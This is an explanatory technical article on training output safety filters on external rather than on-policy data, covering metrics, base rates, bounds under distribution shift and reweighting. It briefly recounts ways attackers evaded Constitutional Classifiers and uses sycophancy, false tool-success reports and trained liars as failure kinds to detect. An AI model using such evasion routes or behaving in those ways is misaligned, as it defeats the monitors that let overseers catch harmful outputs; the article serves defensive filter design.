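# Training safety filters on external data rather than the model's own outputs

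## What an output filter does and where its training data can come from

A safety filter is a classifier that checks a generative model's outputs and blocks or flags those that violate a policy. The policy may forbid instructions for nerve agents, threats against a group, or a chatbot's false claim that it has sent an email. Developers train their models to avoid such outputs, but this training does not always work, so many also use a filter. According to the system card for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, a separate model checks each image after ChatGPT generates it and withholds it if it violates policy.

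The generator is the model that produces the outputs. An output that breaks the policy is a failure, and failures that look alike to the filter, such as explicit threats, make up a failure kind. A filter is trained on labelled examples, and the natural source is the generator's own outputs in ordinary use, also called on-policy data. Most filters are instead trained mainly on external data, or off-policy data, such as tweets, photographs, the outputs of other models, and examples that a language model wrote to order. Once deployed, though, the filter is applied only to the generator's outputs. Whether training on external data works for those outputs is an empirical question, and the answer varies a good deal from case to case.

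### Scores, thresholds and what follows a flag

A filter gives each output a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags the output if the score exceeds a threshold. Training determines how the filter scores outputs, but the builder picks the threshold afterwards and can change it without retraining. A lower threshold catches more failures but also flags more outputs that are acceptable.

Several kinds of classifier can supply the score. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned or prompted for the job. A probe is a far smaller classifier that reads the generator's internal activations, the numbers the generator already computes as it processes text, so it adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same work. Those probes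 judge users' requests for help with cyberattacks, not the model's answers, but the score and threshold work the same way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company added classifiers of this type to its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6.

Some filters score an output while it is being generated. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that updates its score at every token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the answer as soon as the score crosses the threshold. The stopping mechanism needs testing as much as the classifier does. During a bug-bounty trial, one attacker seemed to have beaten the system completely, until the team found that a software error had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the output.

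An output filter's performance also depends on whether it can read the request as well as the response. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) distinguishes prompt moderation, which means judging whether a user's request is unsafe, from response moderation, which means judging whether the response is unsafe given the request. Output filtering is response moderation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got a model to refer to dangerous reagents as food flavorings. A filter that reads only the response has little evidence of harm in such cases. When the Anthropic team switched to a filter that also read the request, attackers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt. This matters for the choice of training data because some external data, such as tweets, doesn't come with a request.

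When the filter flags an output, the system can either block it and return a refusal, or discard it and have the generator try again until an output passes. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues built the second kind of system at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, for *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A small language model continued stories by one sentence, and the filter rejected any continuation in which it detected an injury to a character.

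Sampling again spares the user a refusal, but it makes them much more likely to see a failure on prompts where the generator mostly fails. Suppose nine in ten of its answers to some prompt are failures, and the filter misses 10% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers. With blocking, the user sees a failure 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1) and usually gets a refusal. With sampling until something passes, the chance of a failure is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.099), or 48%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general rule that the chance of ending with a good output is the probability that anything passes multiplied by the share of passing outputs that are good. Extra attempts raise the first factor but not the second, which depends on the generator and the filter.

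The method can also require a lot of computation. In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) consider resampling whole outputs often infeasible. They instead check the text after roughly every sentence and, if a check fails, return only to the last point that passed.

### How to score a filter

A filter tested on 1,000 outputs, 100 of them failures, might flag 90 of the failures and 9 of the 900 acceptable outputs.

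| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of failures that the filter catches | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Miss rate (false negative rate) | share of failures that get through; one minus recall | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| False positive rate | share of acceptable outputs that the filter wrongly flags | 9 of 900, or 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged outputs that really are failures | 90 of 99, or 91% |
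| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.90 |
| AUROC | chance that a random failure scores higher than a random acceptable output | a value of 0.95 would mean 95 such pairs in 100 |

F1 is popular because it combines precision and recall into a single number, but that number hides the balance between them. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 of 82.9% on one moderation test set for a guard model that takes a written policy as part of its prompt. A filter with precision and recall both near 83% would get that score, and so would one with 95% recall and 73.5% precision. Anyone worried about misses would much prefer the second filter.

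AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is useful for comparing filters because it needs no threshold, but it is easy to overrate because it averages over all thresholds, including many that are unusable in practice. If the scores of failures and acceptable outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of only 50% at a 1% false positive rate and about 22% at 0.1%. Some papers instead report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how common failures are, so a filter that scores at random gets an AUPRC close to the share of failures in the test set.

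### What a low base rate does

The base rate is the share of the generator's outputs that are failures. It was 10% in the test set above, far higher than a builder should expect for most policies in a deployed product. While building OpenAI's moderation system, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that hateful content involving threats made up 0.017% of the user prompts they measured in 2022 (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*). This figure only illustrates scale, because it describes prompts rather than model outputs.

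At that rate, one million outputs contain 170 failures. The filter from the table, with its 90% recall, catches 153 and misses 17. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,830 outputs, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. Precision falls from 91% to about 1.5%, and F1 from 0.90 to 0.03, though the filter itself has not changed at all. With π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

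precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

and when π is tiny, the term with f in it swamps the rest. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) works through the same formula with a base rate of 1%, sixty times higher, and the same 90% and 1%; precision is then still only 48%. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) the comparison is with a test for a rare disease: if one person in 10,000 has it, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

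Better recall hardly helps here. Catching all 170 failures would lift precision from 1.5% to 1.7%. Fewer false alarms help a great deal:

| False positive rate | False alarms per million outputs | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 13% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 23% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 60% |

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens to flagged outputs. If people review them, precision determines the workload, and at 1.5% precision reviewers read 66 outputs for every failure they find. If the system resamples instead, a false alarm only uses some extra computing. Ziegler and colleagues resampled, so they could set a threshold low enough that their filter rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations, with no noticeable loss of quality in the stories. The filter rejected 50 to 60% of all samples during resampling, so an accepted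 sentence took two or three tries on average.

A filter that blocks answers can tolerate far fewer false alarms, because each one wrongly refuses a user. The filters that Sharma and colleagues trained for deployment added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited the system's viability. Cunningham and colleagues' replacement flags 0.05%. It uses a probe that takes little compute to pass about 5.5% of traffic on to a stronger classifier, and only the combined score of the two can block an answer. The probe can raise more false alarms because escalating an exchange doesn't affect the user.

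### Five sources of training data

Training examples vary in how closely they are tied to the generator. The least closely tied are those that people made without any generator in mind, such as photographs and the text in public datasets of abusive language. Markov and colleagues describe the text in those datasets as mostly short and often taken from Wikipedia or Twitter. For images, Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes detectors of child sexual abuse material that combine a model for nudity with a model for estimating age, so that no one has to train on actual abuse images. Such a detector can miss abuse in which the child's face is out of view.

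Outputs of other models are closer to the model's own outputs, since they at least read like a machine answering a request. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models on about 85,000 such conversations. They took prompts from a public dataset, had a language model answer each with a specified level of harmful intent, and had another model judge how harmful the answer was. Because the answering model was instructed to respond this way, the dataset borders on synthetic data.

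Fully synthetic data is generated from the content policy. Sharma and colleagues wrote down categories of allowed content, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. They then had a language model without the usual safety training write requests and answers for each category. The builder decides what the examples are about, so rare failures are as easy to include as common ones. But the examples reflect how the builder expects failures to look, or how the model writes them.

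A builder can also collect failures from the generator by choosing prompts that make them more likely. For their story filter, Ziegler and colleagues ran the generator on fan-fiction excerpts selected to make an injury more likely. About 10% of the resulting training examples contained an injury, compared with 2.4% of the test set they used to measure ordinary performance. These failures are the generator's own, in its own style, but which ones appear depends on the prompts selected.

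The closest source is the generator's ordinary outputs, meaning whatever it produces for real users, sampled without regard to content. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used a random sample of assistant responses from live traffic to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in a new model. The same sample could train a filter if it were labeled.

The order is rough, because a synthetic example from a model closely related to the generator may resemble the generator's outputs more than a genuine answer from an unrelated chatbot does. Real training sets also tend to mix sources. Redwood's final training set combined the generator's continuations with 1,492 snippets that contractors wrote by hand to fool the filter, 12,514 paraphrases by the language model GPT-3, and 4,904 snippets that contractors rewrote with software that suggested which words to swap.

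Distance matters because of distribution shift, which is any difference between the examples a filter was trained on and those it checks in use, such as in style, length, topic or the mix of failure types. Coverage is narrower and means how many of the generator's failure types appear in the training data. A source can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a thousand ordinary outputs from the generator match its style but may contain no failures, while a good synthetic set can cover every clause of the policy in prose the generator would never write. Some builders add an unfamiliarity detector (or out-of-distribution detector), which flags outputs unlike the training data whether or not they look unsafe.

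### Why builders use external data

A filter has to work on launch day, before there is any traffic from real users. Until then, the builder can at most run the new generator on prompts that someone made up or borrowed from an older product. These reveal a good deal about how the generator behaves, but not everything. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) of OpenAI argues that some failures inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

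After launch, builders have user traffic but may not be free to use it. Conversations contain names, illnesses and business secrets, and users may not have agreed to let strangers read and label them. Kramár and colleagues included user traffic among their harmless examples after removing personal information. Sharma and colleagues collected theirs from contractors instead of using production data, though they did measure refusals on real conversations. With child abuse images, even possessing the examples is a crime in most cases.

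Even if every user consented, failures would still be scarce. At a rate of 0.017%, finding 1,000 failures by random sampling takes about 5.9 million labels (1,000 / 0.00017). At ten seconds a label, that is about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work for one person. A type of failure that makes up 1% of all failures would have about ten examples in that sample. The gpt-oss-safeguard report notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a guard model that reasons directly from the written policy. But 50,000 ordinary outputs drawn at random would contain only eight or nine failures.

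The true rate for a given generator could be higher or lower than this. A model that refuses most hateful requests will produce less hateful text than its users ask for, but failures that can occur without a bad request, such as flattery or a false report that a tool call succeeded, may be much more common. Newer figures for user messages are of the same order of magnitude. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thinking and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

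Language models can now label text at low cost, which reduces how much people have to check. A model with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, run on the 5.9 million outputs, would flag about 900 failures and 59,000 false alarms. A person would then have to check roughly 60,000 outputs, about a hundredth of the original number. But the labelling model is itself a filter that someone built or prompted without examples of this generator's failures, and the new training set would lack the 100 failures it missed.

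## When a filter trained on outside data can work: the conditions

External data is good enough when the features that mark failures in it also mark the generator's failures. This can go wrong in three ways. The generator may produce the same kinds of failure in different proportions or in a different style. The external data may follow a different labelling rule. Or the data may have no examples of a kind of failure that the generator produces. Real training sets often have all three problems, and fixing one usually doesn't help with the others.

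### Proportions, labelling rules and missing kinds

The mildest problem is a difference in proportions or style between the outside data and the generator's outputs. Suppose a builder trains a filter on abusive tweets, mostly blunt threats full of slang but also some veiled ones, while the generator mostly produces veiled threats in tidy paragraphs. The builder can give the veiled threats more weight or collect more of them, and can add some examples in the generator's style.

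When the labelling rule differs, the same text can get one label in the external data and another under the builder's policy. For example, a hate-speech dataset may label every slur as hateful, while the policy allows a chatbot to quote a slur to explain its history. Training on more data from that source only reinforces the wrong rule. The builder can fix this by relabelling the examples under the policy. To estimate how far apart the two rules are, someone who knows the policy can relabel a few hundred external examples and measure the share of labels that change, even before the generator exists.

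Datasets can differ this way even when they use the same word for a failure. Feng and colleagues call a reply sycophantic if it puts reinforcing the user's beliefs ahead of answering truthfully. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, study a model that drops its usual stance on an everyday question because the user prefers the opposite one. They use questions with no correct answer and do not cover excessive praise. Gushing agreement with a user's false theory is therefore a failure only under the first definition. A dry, sensible-looking paragraph about a savings plan can pass under that definition but fail under the second. Pooling the two datasets under the label "sycophancy" would give the filter contradictory examples.

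Gaps in a filter's training data are hardest to repair when whole kinds of failure are missing. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) separates changes in how often things occur from changes in the support, the set of things that occur at all. The support changes, for example, when some subclasses of a class never appear in the training data. A filter may still catch a missing kind if it resembles something in the data. The guard model that Feng and colleagues trained caught 82.7% of replies that tried to control the user, a kind they had kept out of training, but only 0.6% of false claims about tools. If the filter doesn't catch a missing kind, the builder needs examples of it.

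### How the mix of failures changes recall

Recall in use is an average of the filter's recall on each failure kind, with each kind counted in proportion to how common it is among the generator's failures:

recall in use = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ

Here qₖ is the share of the generator's failures that belong to kind k, and rₖ is the filter's recall on that kind. Recall on an external test set is the same sum with the external shares in place of the q's. The two can be very far apart, as in this invented example:

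| Failure kind | Recall on this kind | Share of external failures | Share of the generator's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit threats | 95% | 90% | 10% |
| Veiled threats | 70% | 9% | 30% |
| False reports that a tool call succeeded | 5% | 1% | 60% |
| **Overall recall** | | **92%** | **34%** |

On the external test set, recall is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 92%. In use, it is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.05, or about 34%. The filter's recall on each kind is the same in both settings, but the kind with only 5% recall goes from 1% of the total to 60%.

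The external test set is also a poor guide to what to improve. Raising recall on false tool reports from 5% to 50% would add 27 percentage points to recall in use, but less than half a point to recall on the external test. A builder tuning the filter against that test might well decide the work wasn't worth doing.

The example optimistically assumes that recall on each kind stays the same when the generator changes the style. If the generator's veiled threats are subtler than the external ones and recall on them drops from 70% to 50%, overall recall in use falls by another 6 points, to 27.5%. Of the total gap of about 64 points, 58 come from the change in proportions and 6 from the change in style. Once someone has estimated the new proportions, the builder can easily recalculate overall recall to account for them. To learn about the effect of style, the builder needs at least some examples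 that read like the generator's.

Before launch, the builder usually won't know what share of the generator's failures will be of each kind. Measuring recall for each kind still helps, because overall recall is a weighted average and can't be lower than the lowest recall for any one kind. If the filter catches at least 70% of every kind, and this holds in the generator's style, it will catch at least 70% overall, whatever the mix of those kinds. In the example, the guaranteed minimum is 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover kinds of failure missing from the list.

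### Why the standard bound on error is of little use here

Machine learning has a well-known theory of classifiers that learn from one source of data and then work on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and then sorts a new user's. They call the training data the source and the data in use the target. Leaving aside a correction for finite samples, their main result is

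target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

Error is the share of all examples that a classifier gets wrong. Any two classifiers of the type under consideration disagree on some share of source examples and some share of target examples. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares that any such pair can produce. λ, the error of the best joint classifier, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of this type can reach. When the source and target labelling rules conflict, no single classifier does well on both, so λ is large.

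The result is attractive because estimating the divergence requires no labels. The builder trains a classifier to tell source examples from target examples, and the more accurately it separates them, the larger the divergence. This is a reasonable guide for spam filters, where a large share of messages are spam and users mostly agree on what counts.

A safety filter is different because failures are so rare. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a filter that passes everything has an error of only 0.01%. So even if the bound guaranteed an error below 0.1%, which would be excellent in most of machine learning, the filter could still miss every failure. To guarantee that it misses at most 10% of failures, the right-hand side of the bound would have to be 0.001% or less.

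Builders usually train on a set where failures are common, say half of the examples. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags about 45% of such a set but only about 1% of the generator's outputs, where failures are rare. A classifier that never flags anything would disagree with the filter at those same rates, so half the divergence between the training set and the outputs is at least 44 percentage points. The bound therefore can't guarantee an error below 44%, and a better filter would raise that minimum.

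Balancing the two sides would remove that problem, but the correction for finite samples would then be an obstacle. Even for the simplest useful family of classifiers (VC dimension 1, in the standard measure of flexibility), reducing the correction to 0.001% takes around ten trillion unlabelled examples from each side. And λ depends on target labels, which the builder doesn't have.

### A bound on the miss rate

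A simpler argument bounds the filter's miss rate on the generator's failures, which is what the builder cares about. For a fixed filter and threshold, let A be the set of outputs that the filter passes. The filter's miss rate on a group of failures is the probability that a failure drawn from that group is in A. This probability is P(A) for external failures and Q(A) for the generator's failures.

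The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outputs. It runs from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Since A is one of the sets in question, the difference between Q(A) and P(A) can't exceed this distance:

Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q)

So the miss rate on the generator's failures is at most the miss rate on external failures plus the total variation distance between the two sets of failures. P(A) should be measured on external failures that the filter did not train on. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) also bounds overall error using total variation distance, but it measures the distance between all the examples in each source, so rare failures barely affect it. The base rate does not appear in the inequality above because both sides concern only failures.

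The inequality is more useful when the two sources' failures are similar. If the sources differ only in the shares of each failure kind, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. If the generator's failures were split 85/12/3 among explicit threats, veiled threats and false tool reports, compared with 90/9/1 for the external failures, the distance would be 5 points. The miss rate on external failures is about 8%, so the miss rate in use would be at most about 13% (it would actually be 11%). With the shares in the table, the distance is 80 points, so the upper bound is 88%, which is too high to be reassuring. The actual miss rate is 66.5%.

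If one kind of failure makes up 60% of the generator's failures and never occurs in the external data, the distance is at least 60 percentage points, and the bound does not rule out the filter missing every failure of that kind.

Differences in style are harder to handle. Total variation counts every difference between two sets of texts, including those that don't affect the filter's decision. Threats in tweets rarely use the same words as threats in a chatbot's paragraphs, so the distance between them is close to 1 and the bound is too loose to be useful. But the filter passes or flags an output based only on its score, so the bound also holds for the distance between the two distributions of scores, which is never larger than the distance between the texts. If the filter scores a threat about the same in slang and in formal prose, the difference in style adds little to this distance.

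Comparing the scores requires a sample of the generator's failures, though, and a builder with a decent sample could simply count how many the filter misses. Ben-David and colleagues also note that no one can estimate this kind of distance accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. A lower limit is easier to get. If a classifier can tell external failures from the generator's failures 80% of the time on a balanced test, the distance is at least 60 points (2 × 0.8 − 1). A builder can learn this way that the bound is useless, but a classifier that does badly doesn't show that the distance is small, since a better one might succeed. The inequality is most useful for showing that the two sets of failures have to match in how the filter scores them.

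The same inequality holds for false positives, but builders rarely need it. Almost all of the generator's ordinary outputs are acceptable, so builders can estimate the false positive rate by running the filter on a large sample of them and counting the flags.

### Reweighting external data, and where it stops working

If the training data contains the right kinds of failure in the wrong proportions, the builder can correct the proportions by importance weighting. Each training example gets a weight equal to its probability density in the target divided by its density in the training source, and training multiplies the loss on that example by the weight. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) notes that the weighted average error is then an unbiased estimate of error on the target. In the example from the table, an explicit threat gets a weight of 10/90,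 or 0.11, a veiled threat gets 30/9, or 3.3, and a false tool report gets 60/1, or 60.

The builder computes these weights by comparing failures in the training set with failures in the model's outputs. Comparing the whole training set with the whole stream of outputs would do harm. If failures made up half the training set and 0.01% of the traffic, each failure would get a weight of 0.0002 and each acceptable example a weight of about 2. Training would then penalize a false alarm ten thousand times as heavily as a miss, and the filter might minimize its loss by passing everything.

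Even with the right weights, a few examples can end up doing most of the work. The usual gauge of this is the effective sample size. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, describe it as the number of samples from the target that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted sample does. The common approximation is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

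A sample of 1,000 external failures in the table's proportions contains 900 explicit threats, 90 veiled threats and 10 false tool reports. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 37,000, so the effective sample size is 27. The ten false tool reports make up 60% of the total weight. If two of them are mislabeled, 12% of the weighted training data is wrong.

Cortes and colleagues show in a two-dimensional simulation that importance weighting can fail badly when the training points are much less spread out than the target points. When the training points were 0.75 times as spread out, the weighted classifier learned the task fairly quickly. When they were 0.3 times as spread out, its error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points. Very few training points fell in the outer regions where many of the target points lay, and those few had very large weights.

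Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights influence a large neural network early in training, but that the effect fades over repeated passes through the data. A network that can fit every training example has little need for tradeoffs between them. Some standard training techniques, such as L2 regularization (a penalty on large parameters), restored part of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton saw no principled way to choose how much to apply. Someone fine-tuning a guard model should therefore check that the weights change its recall on each kind of content. Weights are safer on the test set, where applying them just means recomputing recall using the generator's share of each kind.

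Weighting can't help if the external data has no false tool reports, because there are no examples to multiply by 60. Fang and colleagues prove that the weighted training loss is then always lower than the true loss on the target, because the missing region adds nothing to the sum. Training would therefore not penalize a filter that missed every false tool report.

The effective sample size doesn't show this, and can even improve. If ten more explicit threats replace the ten false tool reports in the example, the effective sample size rises from 27 to about 158, although the data now has no examples of the generator's most common failure. Elvira and colleagues point out that the formula uses only the weights, not the samples themselves. Ten copies of one false report would therefore also count as ten examples.

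Fang and colleagues illustrate the danger with points in four squares, two on the left and two on the right, where the training data comes only from the left. In one version, the labels on the right follow the same pattern as those on the left, and importance weighting works well. In the other, the pattern is reversed, and accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. Nothing in the 200 training points distinguishes the two versions. Fang and colleagues propose using a small labelled sample from the target. Their method uses a separate model to pick out the examples in that sample that look unlike the training data, adds those directly to training, and uses the rest to set the weights. In the four-square example, one labelled point in each right-hand square was enough. Language is much messier, but someone still has to find or write at least a few failures of the kind missing from the training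 data.

### Failures in the text and failures in context

How well a filter's recall on a given kind of failure carries over from one data source to another depends partly on whether the failure is visible in the text itself, as with a slur or a working weapon recipe, or only in context. For example, "I've added the appointment to your calendar" is a good reply if the tool call succeeded and a false report if the tool returned an error.

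Filters should transfer better for failures that are visible in the text, because the decisive evidence is there whichever model wrote it. A weapon recipe has to include materials and steps, even though tone, length and formatting vary from model to model. A filter that has learned to detect that evidence should keep most of its recall on a new generator.

A filter that reads only the calendar reply has no decisive evidence of whether it is false, so at best it can learn how often similar replies were false in the training data. Suppose the builder simulated tools that fail half the time, with a model that always claims success, so half of the training replies were false. If the real tools fail 1% of the time and the generator also always claims success, only 1% of its replies are false. The policy has not changed, but for this filter the labelling rule has, because the same text is now much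 less likely to be a failure. Reweighting the replies can't help when they are identical.

Giving the filter the tool's output helps, because an error message followed by a claim of success is evidence of a false report. The training data must also include failed tool calls, with both honest and false reports of them, so that the filter learns to use this evidence.

Some experimental results fit this argument. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on others. With real samples, the AUROC was 0.87 for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for whether a reply followed the user's instruction, which depends on comparing the reply with the request. These are only three concepts, and they differ in other ways too. Feng and colleagues' guard model is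 a clear exception. It caught none of the insecure code they showed it, though a good programmer could find the flaws by reading, and visible evidence doesn't help a filter that wasn't trained to look for it.

Flattery is a harder test of the argument, because a flattering reply can be word for word what another model would sincerely say. To build a dataset of such replies, Jiang and colleagues asked each of 17 models whether some everyday choice was good or bad, 30 times per topic, and kept the topics on which at least 80% of the answers agreed. Then, in a new conversation, a user stated a preference opposite to the model's usual answer and asked the same question. A reply that switched to the user's side counted as sycophantic. The researchers told the models to write as if answering a neutral question, so a detector couldn't just search for phrases like "your preference is valid". The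 detector received only the reply, without the user's message or the model's usual answer.

If the argument is right, such a detector should do poorly even on the models it trained on, and worse on others. Jiang and colleagues found both when they trained a small language model on replies from one family of models. Its average AUROC, where 50% is chance, was 66.7% on new topics from the same family and 59.5% on other families. Changing families lowered the score by 7 points, but it was already 33 points short of perfect, so most of the difficulty is that the reply contains so little evidence.

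Another result from the same study is less favorable to the argument. When Jiang and colleagues trained on several families at once, AUROC on a family left out of training was 85%, and a detector trained on nine open models reached 78% on OpenAI's closed ones. Their own training method added one or two points to each. These tests used a different protocol from the single-family comparison, so training on several families doesn't explain the whole gap between 59.5% and 85%. Still, the detector clearly learned something that carried over to other models. This may be because models tend to agree on such questions. In Jiang and colleagues' example, a model normally approves of cleaning up after pets but tells a user who doesn't that it's bad. Hardly any model would say that sincerely, so the verdict itself suggests the model is being insincere.

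Context-dependent failures can therefore transfer to some extent when the text contains clues that several generators share, but that may not be enough for a working filter. If the scores for failures and non-failures follow bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUROC of 79% catches about 12% of failures at a 1% false positive rate, and one with an AUROC of 59.5% catches about 2%.

Letting the filter read the user's message would help less with flattery than with tool calls, because the message shows what the user wants to hear but not what the model would have said otherwise. To find that out, the builder can rerun the model with the user's preference removed and compare the answers, which is how Jiang and colleagues got their labels. Each check takes extra computing, so this method suits auditing a sample better than filtering every output.

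With lies, the missing context is what the model believes, which no log records. *Did you lie?* (Cooney and Africa, 2026) found that many of the models trained to lie for testing lie detectors did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. This makes the earlier test results, good or bad, hard to interpret. Cooney and Africa built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify, and concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

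A probe may have an advantage here because it reads the generator's activations, which could hold evidence that doesn't appear in the text. Probes for deception often fail on new kinds of examples too, but *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports a partial remedy for one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the probe used only a few of the main directions along which the training activations vary, it did nearly as well on three unfamiliar deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. The builder still has to pick the right directions, though a language model could identify some of them by judging what each one represented.

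## Using a ready-made filter on a generator it was not trained on

The easiest way to get a filter is to adopt one that someone else has trained. The builder then has no control over the training data or the labelling rule, and either may be a poor fit for the generator. Published tests usually report the loss in performance as a drop in F1, which doesn't show whether the filter misses more failures or raises more false alarms. If the filter still ranks outputs well, the builder only needs to adjust its threshold, but if it can't tell failures from acceptable outputs, the builder needs to retrain or replace it.

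### Text filters trained on social media

In *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested existing filters on 10,166 messages that people had sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot. About 7% of the messages were toxic. Because users wrote the messages, the results are only indirect evidence about filtering a generator's outputs, but they do show how filters trained on social media posts perform on chatbot conversations.

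Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, caught 2.7% of the toxic messages at its recommended threshold of 0.7, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7%. Most of their flags were correct, with precision of 91% and 84% respectively. HateBERT, an open model, caught 77% of the toxic messages, but only 6% of its flags were correct.

Perspective's scores separated toxic from harmless messages much better than its threshold did. In a trial batch, only one of 48 toxic messages scored below about 0.04, so a threshold there would have given 98% recall. It would also have flagged roughly a third of the harmless messages, far too many to use it for blocking. Lin and colleagues instead used this low threshold to skip messages that were almost certainly harmless, which cut their labelling by about 60%.

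To isolate the effect of training data, they trained the same small language model on six older toxicity datasets, one at a time and then all together, and compared the results with training on half of their own data:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieReview | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| HSTA | 23% | 16% | 0.19 |
| Jigsaw | 57% | 19% | 0.28 |
| ToxiGen | 20% | 61% | 0.31 |
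| All six older datasets | 50% | 37% | 0.43 |
| RealToxicPrompts | 37% | 68% | 0.48 |
| ConvAbuse | 60% | 47% | 0.52 |
| ToxicChat | 76% | 69% | 0.72 |

The best outside source was ConvAbuse, whose conversations with earlier chatbots most closely match the test setting. Even with ConvAbuse, recall varied by about 11 points between training runs. Pooling all six datasets gave a worse filter than using either of the best two alone, so more outside data is not always better. Markov and colleagues likewise found that public datasets worked poorly for OpenAI's own traffic.

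Text written by a generator can be easier to filter than text written by people. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six language models simple prompts about 34 identity groups, with and without jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. They discarded refusals, labelled the remaining 7,838 texts by hand, and ran eight hate-speech filters on them. The filters' F1 scores ranged from 0.730 to 0.864. Perspective, one of the filters, scored 0.821, compared with 0.679 on posts written by people. One likely reason is that nine in ten hateful texts came from jailbroken models, which Shen and colleagues think tend to write more blatantly toxic sentences.

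However, scores varied considerably between generators. Perspective's F1 was 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 but 0.621 on text from GPT-4, and OpenAI's moderation service fell from 0.905 to 0.658. According to Shen and colleagues, the main reasons are that GPT-4's texts were harder to read, with a more varied vocabulary, and that they contained far more swearing. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, often in emphatic praise of the group in question.

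Swearing in harmless text causes false alarms, not misses. F1 in this study is the average of one F1 for hateful texts and another for harmless ones. Together with the published counts and Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts, that is enough to work out its recall:

| Perspective on text from | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts | 1,079 | 321 |
| Harmless texts | 422 | 726 |
| F1 | 0.878 | 0.621 |
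| Harmless texts wrongly flagged | 18.5% | 53.7% |
| Hateful texts caught (calculated) | about 94% | about 98% |

Perspective caught slightly more of GPT-4's hateful texts than of GPT-3.5's, and its lower F1 on GPT-4 came entirely from false alarms. A builder who took the lower score to mean that the filter was missing more hate speech would have fixed the wrong problem. False alarms would probably be rarer in ordinary use, since a model swears less when it hasn't been jailbroken.

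Shen and colleagues conclude that filters become less effective on newer models. The evidence for a general trend is weak because it comes mainly from two models by one developer. Between those two models, the score of TweetHate, a filter trained on tweets, fell only slightly, from 0.840 to 0.824.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They reran the filters on the original texts and found similar overall scores and the same gap between the two generators. Their F1 for Perspective was 0.933 on GPT-3.5 and 0.613 on GPT-4. Both figures match the table above if F1 is calculated for hateful texts alone, so the apparent improvement on GPT-3.5 probably reflects a difference in how the two teams calculated F1, with Perspective behaving much the same both times.

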